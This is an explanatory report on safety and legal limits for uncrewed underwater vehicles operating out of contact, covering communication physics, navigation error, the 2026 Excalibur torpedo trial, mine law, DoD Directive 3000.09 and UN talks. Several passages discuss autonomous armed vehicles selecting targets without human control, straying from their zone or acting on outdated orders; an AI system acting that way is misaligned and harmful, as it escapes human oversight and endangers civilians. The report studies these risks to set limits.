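# Safety limits for uncrewed underwater vehicles that operate without direct human control

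## Why underwater vehicles operate out of contact, and what can go wrong

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is a submersible with nobody aboard. Scientists use UUVs to map the seabed and measure currents, and call the self-guiding kind autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs). Navies use UUVs to look for mines and survey the seabed, and increasingly want them for long patrols, for example along undersea cables and pipelines. Some underwater robots are steered by a pilot on a ship through a control cable, but patrol vehicles usually don't have one. Once a patrol vehicle dives, its operators no longer have a live picture, know its exact position or have a way to call it off, so anything that restrains it must already be on board.

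### What seawater does to a signal

Seawater conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives small currents, and the wave's energy goes into heating the water. Engineers express the loss as a skin depth, the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 37% of its starting value. For ocean water the skin depth is roughly

$$\delta \approx \frac{250}{\sqrt{f}}\ \text{metres},$$

with the frequency $f$ in hertz. A broadcast signal at 1 MHz has a skin depth of 25 cm, so a single metre of water leaves about 2% of its amplitude. At the gigahertz frequencies of GPS and satellite phones, where the formula no longer quite holds, the distance is about a centimetre.

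Navies use very low radio frequencies to reach their crewed submarines underwater. At 20 kHz the skin depth of seawater is nearly 2 m, and a sensitive receiver 10 or 20 m down can pick up a powerful shore station. Transmitting at this frequency requires an aerial hundreds of metres high, which no submersible can carry, so messages go only from shore to submarine, at a few hundred bits per second at best. A shallow uncrewed vehicle with the right receiver could receive an order to return, but it could not reply the same way.

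Sound carries farther through seawater than radio or light. It travels at about 1,500 m/s, more than four times its speed in air, and at 10 kHz the water absorbs only about 1 decibel per kilometre. At 100 kHz the loss exceeds 30 decibels per kilometre, so long-range links must use low frequencies, which offer little bandwidth for data. Echoes from the surface and the seabed overlap the signal and blur it. Layers of warmer and colder water bend the sound, so almost none of it can reach some vehicles only a few kilometres away. A long-standing rule of thumb is that the range in kilometres multiplied by the data rate in kilobits per second has a practical limit of about 40. That would allow 4 kbit/s at 10 km, but working systems often achieve far less.

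| Link | Typical reach | Typical data rate | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS and satellite-phone radio, under water | Centimetres | None in practice | – |
| Very-low-frequency radio from shore | Thousands of km, to a depth of 10–20 m | Up to a few hundred bit/s, to the vehicle only | Negligible travel time; slow messages |
| Acoustic modem | 1–10 km | About 0.1–10 kbit/s | 0.7 s per km |
| Low-frequency long-range sound | 100 km or more | A few bit/s | Over a minute per 100 km |
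| Blue-green light | Tens of metres in clear water | Megabits per second | Negligible |
| Satellite link, aerial above the surface | Worldwide | From a few kbit/s upwards | Around a second to a minute |

The low data rate is often a bigger problem than the delay. An operator who sends a stop command over 5 km of water gets the acknowledgement about seven seconds later, which is acceptable for many tasks. But a modest sonar image of 100 kilobytes takes 13 minutes to send at 1 kbit/s, so a human who wants to judge what the vehicle has found gets a summary written by the vehicle's software instead. Anyone with a hydrophone can also hear the modem, so a vehicle that must stay hidden on a military patrol will stay quiet.

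An underwater vehicle can restore GPS and satellite contact within minutes by surfacing to bring its aerial above the water, though small aerials sit low and waves wash over them. At the surface, the vehicle is exposed to ships and to anyone watching.

Demonstrations of remote control at great distance do not change this, because satellites cover the distance and the obstacle is the last hundred metres of water. In 2025 the Royal Navy controlled its experimental UUV, XV Excalibur, in British waters from a command centre in Australia some 10,000 miles (16,000 km) away, according to TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel*. The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* reports that the technology behind the link is unclear, as is the way the vehicle and its control centre share a picture of the surroundings. The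 few physically possible options are an aerial at the surface, a buoy on a line, or an acoustic relay through a nearby boat or seabed station, and each ties the vehicle to the surface or to a helper within a few kilometres.

### What "without direct control" means

A UUV operates without direct control during any period in which no human can see what it senses or change what it does. The same vehicle may be under direct control on the surface, with its satellite link up, and operating without direct control ten minutes later at a depth of 50 m. A low-bandwidth acoustic link allows only partial control. If a ship overhead receives the vehicle's position once a minute and can send an abort code, a human can stop the mission but cannot see what the sonar detects.

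How much the silence matters depends on what the software may decide in the meantime.

The simplest vehicles follow a fixed plan, a list of waypoints, depths, speeds and times written by a human before launch. The software keeps the vehicle on course, aborts the mission if there is a fault, and makes few other decisions. This makes both the vehicle's behavior and its failures predictable. For example, if a fishing fleet moves into the area after the plan is written, the vehicle will still follow its planned route into the nets.

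Other vehicles replan their own route to avoid an obstacle, shorten a leg when the battery runs low, or take a second look at a sonar contact. This makes them safer in some respects, because they can respond to things the planner did not foresee, but it also means that nobody ashore can say exactly where the vehicle is at a given hour. At most, people ashore can say where it should not be, provided that someone has set a boundary and the vehicle estimates its own position accurately enough to observe it.

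Some vehicles can select and attack a target. Sensor readings then trigger force against a particular vessel that no human has chosen. Operators cannot undo a torpedo hit the way they can correct a poor route at the next contact.

An armed vehicle does not necessarily have this last ability. It might follow a fixed plan to a firing point, come up, and wait for a human to identify the target and order the launch. The weapon can also do part of the selection. The American Mk 48 torpedo can home on sound or be guided through a wire, according to The Maritime Executive. Even when a human has ordered the launch, a torpedo that homes on sound may find a vessel the human did not intend to target. Anyone assessing an armed system therefore has to ask which targeting decisions software makes, in both the vehicle and the torpedo, and which a human has made beforehand.

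### Size, endurance and position

The US Navy classifies UUVs by diameter. Small ones measure up to 10 inches (25 cm), medium ones up to 21 inches (53 cm, the width of a standard torpedo tube), large ones up to 84 inches (2.1 m), and extra-large ones exceed that. Endurance tends to grow with size, from hours for many small vehicles to weeks for extra-large ones. Excalibur is 12 m long and 2 m across and displaces 19 tonnes, according to the Royal Navy (2025), which classes it as extra-large although it is just under the US threshold. Size matters for safety limits because larger vehicles can spend more time out of contact and do more damage in a collision. A 19-tonne vehicle can sink a yacht that a torpedo-tube vehicle of a few hundred kilograms may only dent.

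A submerged vehicle has no GPS and must work out its own position. The basic method is dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position and the vehicle's speed, heading and elapsed time. Errors accumulate until the next outside fix. A compass error of one degree puts the vehicle 17 m to one side for each kilometre it travels, and an unmeasured current of a quarter of a metre per second carries it 900 m off in an hour. Better instruments slow the growth of these errors, some by measuring speed against the seabed. Determining how far a particular vehicle drifts requires test data from that vehicle.

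Claims that new devices have solved the navigation problem need some care. In October 2025 the Royal Navy (2025) announced that Excalibur had carried a quantum optical atomic clock from Infleqtion, the first use of such a device at sea in an underwater vessel. The Maritime Executive says the clock allows accurate navigation over much longer periods, and hence long-range covert missions. But the Royal Navy's announcement describes precision timing, and ordinary clocks already keep time well enough for dead reckoning. A very good clock does help a vehicle measure its distance from an acoustic beacon, where a timing error of a thousandth of a second corresponds to 1.5 m of water, but it does not correct for a compass error or an unmeasured current.

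### How far practice has come

Unarmed UUVs already make working sorties from submarines. In 2025 the attack submarine USS Delaware launched and recovered a medium UUV through a torpedo tube. The vehicle was a REMUS 600 with docking equipment from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, and the US Navy reported that it made three sorties of 6 to 10 hours each. ASDNews' *REMUS 620 Validated for Torpedo Tube Deployment* (2025), which carries a release from the shipbuilder and UUV maker HII, describes the Delaware operation as the first launch and recovery of its kind on a forward deployment.

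A UUV moving at 1.5 m/s covers between 32 and 54 km in that time. Unless its route loops close to the submarine, it spends most of such a sortie out of acoustic modem range. The vehicle also had trouble returning. In an earlier attempt in a Norwegian fjord, it failed several times to re-enter the tube, and a surface support vessel had to pick it up; the team later found a damaged part. The work has continued to focus on docking. Naval News' *US Navy continues AUV* (2025) describes a later test in which a vehicle docked with a capsule inside a submerged, fixed torpedo tube and then swam out backwards. The engineers' lessons from that test concerned vehicle control and communications protocols, and the limits on an uncrewed patrol depend on both.

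A year later, on 13 September 2026, the US Navy and the Royal Navy launched a Mk 48, the standard American heavyweight torpedo, from Excalibur at the British Underwater Test & Evaluation Centre on the west coast of Scotland. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts. The US Navy called the event a proof of concept with an exercise torpedo, while the British government called it a historic live firing. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that neither country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. Both accounts can be right. An exercise torpedo runs through the water like an armed one but carries instruments in place of the warhead, so "live" presumably means that a real torpedo left the vehicle and ran.

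The trial, known as Project Broadsword and Trial Iron, falls under the second pillar of AUKUS, the shared-technology part of the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. TechRadar lists the American participants as the Navy's Rapid Capabilities Office, the Navy staff office OPNAV N97, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Naval Undersea Warfare Center at Keyport. They worked with the Royal Navy and industry. Approval came in February 2026, and New Atlas' *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* describes seven months as short for this kind of work. The experiment lasted three weeks, according to Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*.

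Excalibur has no torpedo tubes, and its standard payload bay is too short for the 19-foot (5.8 m) Mk 48 torpedo. Military Times judged from the video that the torpedo hung in a cradle under the hull. The torpedo was nearly half as long as the vehicle and weighed about 1.7 tonnes, close to a tenth of the vehicle's displacement. Sources disagree on the model. The Maritime Executive identifies it as a Mod 7, the latest version, and Shephard Media as a Mod 4.

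The US Navy said in a release quoted by Military Times that the trial validated "the mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of an American weapon on an allied autonomous vessel. This means that the torpedo fitted, the vehicle and the weapon exchanged the necessary signals, and the launch worked. The navies did not claim to have tested whether Excalibur could find a target, tell it apart from other ships, or hold fire when it should.

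Very little is public about who gave the firing command. Military Times and Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) both drew on the official statements, and neither reported who ordered the launch or over what link. The Maritime Executive described the firing as remote, which would mean a person gave the command, but cited no source. Shephard Media reported that the vehicle carried a specialist management system to fire and control the torpedo. Such a system could act on a remote order, a launch time programmed in advance, or a decision by onboard software. The first two are much more likely on a test range, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the software chose a target. The trial is therefore good evidence that a UUV can carry and release a heavyweight torpedo, but it provides no evidence about attacks without direct control.

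The next phase may come closer to that question. Under Project CUTLASS, the US Navy and its partners will move to the Dive-XL, an extra-large UUV from the American defence company Anduril. According to Naval Today, the agenda covers payload integration data, command and control architectures, and tactical employment scenarios. For command and control, a navy would have to settle who may order a launch and what the vehicle does when it cannot reach anyone. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think-tank, told the news agency AFP that a lethal payload shows uncrewed systems can do more than surveillance, a remark carried in Gulf News' *US torpedo test-fired from UK sea drone for first time*. The Maritime Executive places the trial within Atlantic Bastion, a British programme to protect North Atlantic cables and pipelines with crewed and uncrewed systems.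 Other navies also patrol these busy waters.

### The hazards

Every UUV can cause a collision, even if it is unarmed and no enemy is present. The ascent is the most dangerous part of a patrol, because the vehicle leaves fairly empty water and enters the layer that holds hulls, nets and small boats. A loaded tanker's hull can extend more than 20 m below the surface. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced into the Japanese training ship Ehime Maru, killing nine people, even though the submarine had a full crew, working sonar and a periscope. A UUV has fewer means of checking what is above it. Each extra surfacing restores human control but also repeats the riskiest manoeuvre.

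Losing the vehicle is more common and usually less serious. A UUV can flood, get caught in a net or run out of power, and its operators learn of it only when an expected message fails to arrive. Even then, they cannot tell whether the vehicle is wrecked or just has a broken aerial. A lost UUV may drift into shipping lanes, and someone else may recover it, along with its data and any torpedo it carries.

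If a vehicle's dead reckoning is wrong, it can stray into another state's waters and still pass every internal check, because each check relies on the same wrong position estimate. The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast, and by treaty a foreign underwater vehicle in innocent passage there must travel on the surface and show its flag. A submerged military UUV that enters by accident looks the same as one sent to spy.

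Orders can also become outdated while a vehicle is out of contact. A ceasefire may begin, a government may withdraw its consent, or a rescue may start in the patrol area. On 7 May 1945 the crewed German submarine U-2336 sank two merchant ships off the Scottish coast, days after the German command had ordered its submarines to stop attacking. The commander said that the order had never reached him. A UUV could also miss such an order, and it has no crew who might hear rumours that a war is nearly over and consider holding off.

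Attacking the wrong vessel is the most serious error a single armed vehicle can make. Underwater sensors rely mostly on sound and give only partial evidence, so the vehicle may mistake a neutral merchant ship, a friendly submarine or a fishing boat near a warship for a target. Even if it classifies a vessel correctly, an attack may be wrong because the crew may have surrendered or be pulling survivors from the water, with no change in the vessel's sound. Humans with a live picture also make these mistakes, but they can ask for more information, and another person can intervene.

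Any of these events can lead to escalation between states. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew lifted an unarmed American ocean glider out of the South China Sea within sight of the US ship that had come to collect it. The United States protested, and China returned the glider five days later. Nobody was hurt, and the low stakes probably made both the seizure and the settlement easier. Armed UUVs would raise the stakes. An observer who detects a submerged vehicle may be unable to tell whether it carries a camera or a torpedo, and may choose to act before finding out. The vehicle's operators may learn of an incident hours after the other government has begun to respond, and may be unable to stop the vehicle from making things worse.

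Operators can use four main limits to reduce these hazards. The operating zone confines the vehicle to a stated area, depth range and period, and exclusion areas mark places it must not enter even within that zone. The surfacing interval, the planned time between one surfacing and the start of the next ascent, limits how long position errors can grow and orders can go without an update. At a check-in, a human reviews the vehicle's report and decides whether it may continue, and any time-limited permission expires unless a human renews it. For an armed vehicle, the target profile defines the only sensor readings and circumstances in which it may attack.

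## What law and military policy already require

No treaty deals specifically with uncrewed underwater vehicles, so anyone writing limits for a patrol has to work from older rules on mines and torpedoes, the general law of war, the law of the sea, and the military policy of the state that owns the vehicle. Few of these rules set a numerical limit. The main exception is the one-hour limit in the oldest rule on weapons left unattended at sea.

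### The one-hour rule of 1907

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them, and many broke loose and drifted. The Chinese delegation told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that such mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians in coastal waters. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII in response. Article 1 (U.S. Department of State text) allows a state to lay unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they miss their target.

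Apart from the clause on torpedoes, the convention covers only automatic contact mines, and under Article 7 it applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party. A historical study from the US Naval War College, *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure without touching it. An armed UUV, which steers itself and detects ships with sensors, fits the wording even less.

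The rules have nevertheless outlasted the treaty as customary law, meaning practice that states accept as binding whether or not they have signed a treaty. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval officers, keeps the one-hour limit for free-floating mines. It also prohibits laying any mine that does not neutralise itself when it comes loose or when control over it "is otherwise lost", and requires torpedoes to sink or become harmless at the end of their run. The Newport Manual of 2023, a restatement from the US Naval War College, keeps the rules for floating mines and torpedoes. Neither manual is binding in itself, though the historical study finds evidence that states are coming to accept San Remo's mine articles as custom.

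Some lawyers would extend the same logic to armed UUVs, which can also remain lethal when no one is able to stop them. The 1907 delegates thought it reasonable to make engineers build in a safeguard against that danger. There is also a precedent for reading the convention by its purpose: in 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American mine-laying off Nicaragua, held that a state that lays mines without any warning to shipping breaches the humanitarian principles underlying Hague VIII.

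The argument's weakness is that the one-hour limit was meant for weapons that drift with the current and explode against whatever they touch. The same convention lets an anchored mine stay armed for months with nobody controlling it. So the drafters accepted a long absence of control if the weapon stayed in a known place, and a UUV that keeps to its operating zone has more in common with the anchored mine. A literal one-hour limit would also rule out most armed patrols. Even the unarmed sorties from USS Delaware lasted 6 to 10 hours.

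The one-hour limit that the 1907 Hague Convention sets for unanchored mines does not suit UUVs well. A mine on a slow current drifts less than a kilometre in an hour, but a UUV travelling at 1.5 m/s could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 90 square kilometres. The convention's rule for moored mines, which must become harmless as soon as they break loose, transfers better. A UUV has in effect broken loose when it leaves its zone, or when its position estimate is too poor to show whether it has left, and its weapons should lock at that point. No court or treaty requires this reading, but it follows the 1907 scheme more closely than applying the one-hour limit to UUVs would.

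Under Article 3, states that stop watching their anchored mines must notify shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. Applying the same rule to UUVs would reveal covert patrols. The San Remo Manual waives notification for mines that can detonate only against military objectives, and a navy might claim the same exception for a UUV with a narrow target profile. The strength of that claim would depend on how reliably the profile excluded everything except military objectives.

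### Duties in every attack

The general law of war applies to an attack from a UUV as it does to any other. Those fighting must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, which are the main duties listed in a report on the UN weapons talks by Anews, a Turkish news outlet. These duties fall on people, so the commander who sends out an armed vehicle must meet them in advance for every attack it might make.

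The principle of distinction permits attacks only on military objectives. At sea these are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture would bring a definite military advantage. Warships qualify by their nature. A merchant ship is normally protected, but can lose its protection by carrying enemy troops, laying mines or sailing in an enemy convoy. Its legal status therefore depends on what it is doing, so correctly identifying a large merchant ship by sonar does not establish whether it may be attacked. This is a strong reason to limit a vehicle that is out of contact to attacking objects that are military by nature.

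Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. No sensor can measure military advantage, which can change quickly. Sinking a supply ship may give a large advantage just before a landing but almost none if the landing is called off. A commander can compare harm and advantage before launch, but the comparison holds only for the circumstances assumed at the time, so the authority to attack must expire before those circumstances are likely to change.

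The duty of precaution is the hardest to meet from under water. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and an operator might argue that nobody could have recalled a submerged vehicle. But because someone chose how long the vehicle would be out of reach, a court could fairly ask whether a shorter interval between surfacings or a smaller zone was also practicable. No court has yet had to decide this.

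The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 also requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked. A UUV cannot take survivors aboard, and crewed submarines have long had trouble doing so. But a UUV can surface at a safe distance and report the survivors' position, and planners should have a reason for leaving this out.

Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, has warned that the difficulty of predicting and limiting what autonomous weapons do makes all these rules harder to follow. The operator of a submerged vehicle cannot correct a bad forecast by looking again, as an ordinary attacker can, so the forecast has to be good enough to cover the whole period out of contact.

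### Territorial seas, collisions and the status of a UUV

Most patrols take place in peacetime, when the law of the sea matters more than the law of war. Article 20 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" to surface and show their flag in a foreign territorial sea. The equivalent 1958 article mentioned only submarines, so the later wording easily covers a vehicle without a crew. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts its navigation rules as customary law.

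A UUV may not patrol a foreign state's territorial sea without that state's consent, even on the surface. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, but this covers only continuous and expeditious travel through the territorial sea or to and from a port, and a patrol loiters. Passage also stops being innocent if the vessel collects information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence, launches a military device or carries out surveys, and a UUV on patrol is probably doing at least one of these. A planner without the coastal state's consent should therefore treat its territorial sea as an exclusion area, with a margin for navigation error. The rules are looser in international straits, where most naval powers hold that submarines may pass through submerged. It is less clear whether a UUV travelling alone has the same right.

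The collision regulations of 1972 apply to vessels on the high seas and connected waters. They require a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", a safe speed, and lights that other ships can see. They define a vessel as any craft used, or capable of being used, "as a means of transportation on water". Lawyers disagree about whether this definition covers a survey vehicle that carries only its own instruments, and about whether cameras and hydrophones count as a proper lookout with no human watching or listening. The rules are written for ships that meet on the surface and give no guidance for a vehicle about to come up beneath one. Since the other ship's crew will not know whether a UUV is legally a vessel, the safe course is to equip and program a surfacing UUV as if the regulations applied in full.

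The dispute over status has bigger consequences for naval vehicles. The 1982 convention defines a warship as a ship of the armed forces that bears external marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and has a crew under military discipline. Some argue that a UUV's operators, ashore or in a mother ship, are its crew, and others that the vehicle is equipment belonging to whatever launched it rather than a ship.

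If an uncrewed underwater vehicle counts as a warship, other states may not seize it in peacetime, and in war it may exercise the rights of a belligerent at sea, which on the usual view include making attacks. Only warships have those wartime rights, but state-owned ships on non-commercial government service are also immune from seizure, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not require them to have a crew. The United States called the ocean glider that China took in 2016 a "sovereign immune vessel". China's defence ministry called it an unidentified device that its sailors had picked up for the safety of navigation. China returned the glider, but neither government conceded the point.

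Treating an armed vehicle as part of the weaponry of a crewed warship or shore command avoids some of these problems. It then matters a good deal which commander is responsible for the vehicle while it is away, and a patrol order that leaves this vague makes the legal position worse. National marks on the hull are a precaution that costs almost nothing.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

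States also bind their own forces through policy. The most detailed public example is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which is relevant to the American partners in the Excalibur trial. The department issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and rewrote it as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Both versions define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

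The two versions differ on the points that matter most to a vehicle out of contact:

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Complete an engagement in the time the commander and operator intend | Same |
| Area | No express limit | Complete it within the intended geographic area |
| If the weapon cannot keep to these limits | End the engagement or seek operator input | Same |
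| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage new targets by itself | No equivalent clause; degraded communications appear among the causes of "failure" |
| Standard of proof from testing | Measures must "ensure" these results | Measures must give "sufficient confidence" |

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the area limit is new. He takes the paragraph to mean that the Pentagon cannot field weapons unbounded in time and geography. The limit is still loose, because the directive sets no maximum and a commander may intend a large area and a long time. It also governs only the engagement, meaning the attack itself, so it does not restrict how long an armed vehicle may roam before attacking. The fallback is stricter than it looks for a submerged UUV, because the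 vehicle would need to surface or have a working acoustic link to obtain operator input, and otherwise the only permitted course is to stop.

The Pentagon's 2012 policy barred designers from building a weapon that waits for a human to select its targets but starts selecting them itself if it loses communications. The 2023 text drops that clause. This weakens the policy, but less than it first appears, because such a weapon has an autonomous mode, and any weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior approval unless it fits an exemption. Scharre's commentary does not mention the change. Someone writing limits for an armed patrol can restore the 2012 sentence, which is clearer than anything that replaced it.

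Senior approval comes from three officials before development and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, mission, environment or targets change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and since 2023 any one of the reviewing officials can request a waiver.

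The exemptions are of little use to a UUV operating out of contact. One covers autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, but only if they are "operator-supervised", meaning operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Operators cannot do that for a vehicle at 100 m with no communications link. If the vehicle selects its own targets, even in self-defence, the full review applies.

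A weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a particular target group, such as a flotilla, and the weapon attacks only its members. A weapon ordered to attack any submarine of a given class is autonomous, however precisely the order describes the class, because a type of vessel does not count as a selected group. Homing torpedoes can qualify as semi-autonomous if crews use procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be within the seeker's range when it switches on. This is much easier to arrange in empty water than in a shipping lane.

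The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it sets no limits for the great majority of UUVs. It also does not apply to mines. For about two decades the US Navy kept a mine called CAPTOR, a moored capsule that released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. An armed UUV resting on the seabed would do much the same job, and a service that classed it as a mine could argue that no senior review was necessary. Hitoshi Nasu and David Letts, two specialists in military law, discussed in a 2020 article whether such systems are warships, torpedoes or naval mines. An approving officer should get the classification in writing before accepting that the directive does not apply.

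The directive does not require a human to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", refers to broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. American policy therefore allows for a UUV that attacks while out of contact, provided the vehicle passes review.

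The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. No replacement had become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to work from. An unpublished revision could exist, so anyone with official access should check. By law, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, and must also notify Congress of waivers.

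Proposals for the revision differ. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon extended to the software that assigns targets and directs the force, because the lethal decision may be made there rather than in the munition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update but not a complete rewrite. For UUVs, the CSIS proposal would require separate review of a mission system that picks targets for several vehicles, even if each vehicle only fired at the targets it was given.

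### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The directive governs which weapons the Pentagon may build and field, while joint targeting doctrine describes how American forces choose what to attack. The military revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future of targeting discusses moving beyond systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for what happens in their area.

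Asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement describes current practice and doesn't amend the directive, which permits weapons that select and strike targets autonomously after review. It also doesn't specify which decisions are critical. The chapter on the future is not an order to field anything.

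Neither human approval nor human monitoring fits a submerged vehicle very well, because both require a communications link. A person who learns of an attack only when the vehicle next surfaces has not monitored it. For the Pentagon's statement to hold for an armed UUV, a human must make the decision before the dive or at a check-in, and the decision must concern something specific enough to count as a target.

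### The limits that the Red Cross and SIPRI propose

The ICRC has made the best-known proposal for turning the general duties into specific limits. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. States would limit the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature. They would also limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and the situations in which the weapons are used, for example to those where no civilians are present. Humans should be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

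Duration and area correspond to the time-limited permission and the operating zone. Scale, which patrol planners most easily forget, covers the number of attacks that may follow from one human decision. For an armed UUV, the obvious limit is a single launch, after which the weapons lock until the next check-in. That would give a human a chance to discover a mistake before the vehicle repeats it.

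*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), groups possible measures into three kinds. The first kind restricts the weapon's targets, running time, range, and behavior when something fails. The second restricts the environment, for instance by using the weapon only where civilians are absent or by warning them to keep away. The third is human supervision by an operator who can follow events and step in.

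Operators can do little to supervise an underwater vehicle between contacts, so the other measures have to compensate. The environment is harder to control at sea than on land because the ocean can't be fenced off and fishing boats follow the fish. A patrol area far below the draught of any surface ship is close to free of civilians, although it may still contain neutral or friendly submarines. Operators therefore have to rely mostly on restrictions built into the weapon, which are also the only measures they can fully verify before launch. The study doesn't specify how much of one measure makes up for less of another, and there is no accepted formula for how much tighter a zone has to be when supervision drops from constant to once a day.

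The ICRC's demand for timely intervention is difficult to reconcile with an armed UUV that selects its own targets while out of contact and, read strictly, would rule out such a vehicle. A navy might answer that a short authorization that expires automatically serves the same purpose. Expiry does prevent the vehicle from acting on outdated orders, but it does not help if an attack goes wrong ten minutes after the dive.

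### The UN weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group of governmental experts that handles most of this work agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These limits are close to the ICRC's list, but each state decides when they are necessary.

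In 2026 the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews. In November the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva, gave them a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, together with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

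Support for negotiations is broad. Anews reported that 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for an instrument, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke in favor of a treaty at the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a mandate. According to Anews, the United States and Russia are reportedly among those opposed to immediate negotiations on binding rules.

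Those who want binding rules argue that the general duties leave too much to each state's judgement. An operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. The UN human rights office adds that such weapons could reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. Specific limits would also be easier to check than a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a good argument at sea, because two navies could compare a maximum time without contact or a ban on repeat attacks, but they cannot compare intentions in the same way.

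Opponents reply that existing law already covers these weapons adequately. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 U.S. government paper that argues automated target identification can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. It also reports that senior officials think the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do. Supporters see a particular use for them where communications are jammed or absent, as in the deep sea. The accuracy argument is weaker there because it depends on sensors that outperform a human observer, and a submerged vehicle often has only sound to go on and no operator to consult.

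Even if states reach an agreement in 2028, it would bind only those that join, probably some years later. Until then, a navy planning an armed patrol has to choose its own figures for duration, area and scale, and be ready to defend them under the general law.

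## Setting the operating zone

A planner sets the operating zone before launch, in five steps:

1. Choose the area that the task needs.
2. Remove the exclusion areas.
3. Set limits on depth, height above the seabed and time.
4. Move the boundaries inward by a margin for navigation error.
5. Choose what the vehicle does when it reaches a limit.

The margin at the boundary and the vehicle's response to a breach need the most thought. A submerged vehicle compares its estimated position with the boundary, and the margin has to allow for an estimate that can be wrong by kilometres. At sea, stopping can be more dangerous than carrying on, even though it is the obvious response to a breach.

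### Choosing the area and removing exclusion areas

A UUV can patrol in segregated water, which other users keep out of, or in open water, which it shares with them. The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) describes a trade-off between segregation and the ability to detect and avoid others, with little ability needed in fully segregated water and a great deal in open water. It recommends that vehicles without an adequate sense-and-avoid system go beyond their controller's sight only in controlled or segregated areas. Every long submerged patrol goes beyond sight, so a planner whose vehicle cannot reliably detect a hull above it or a net ahead should look for segregated water first.

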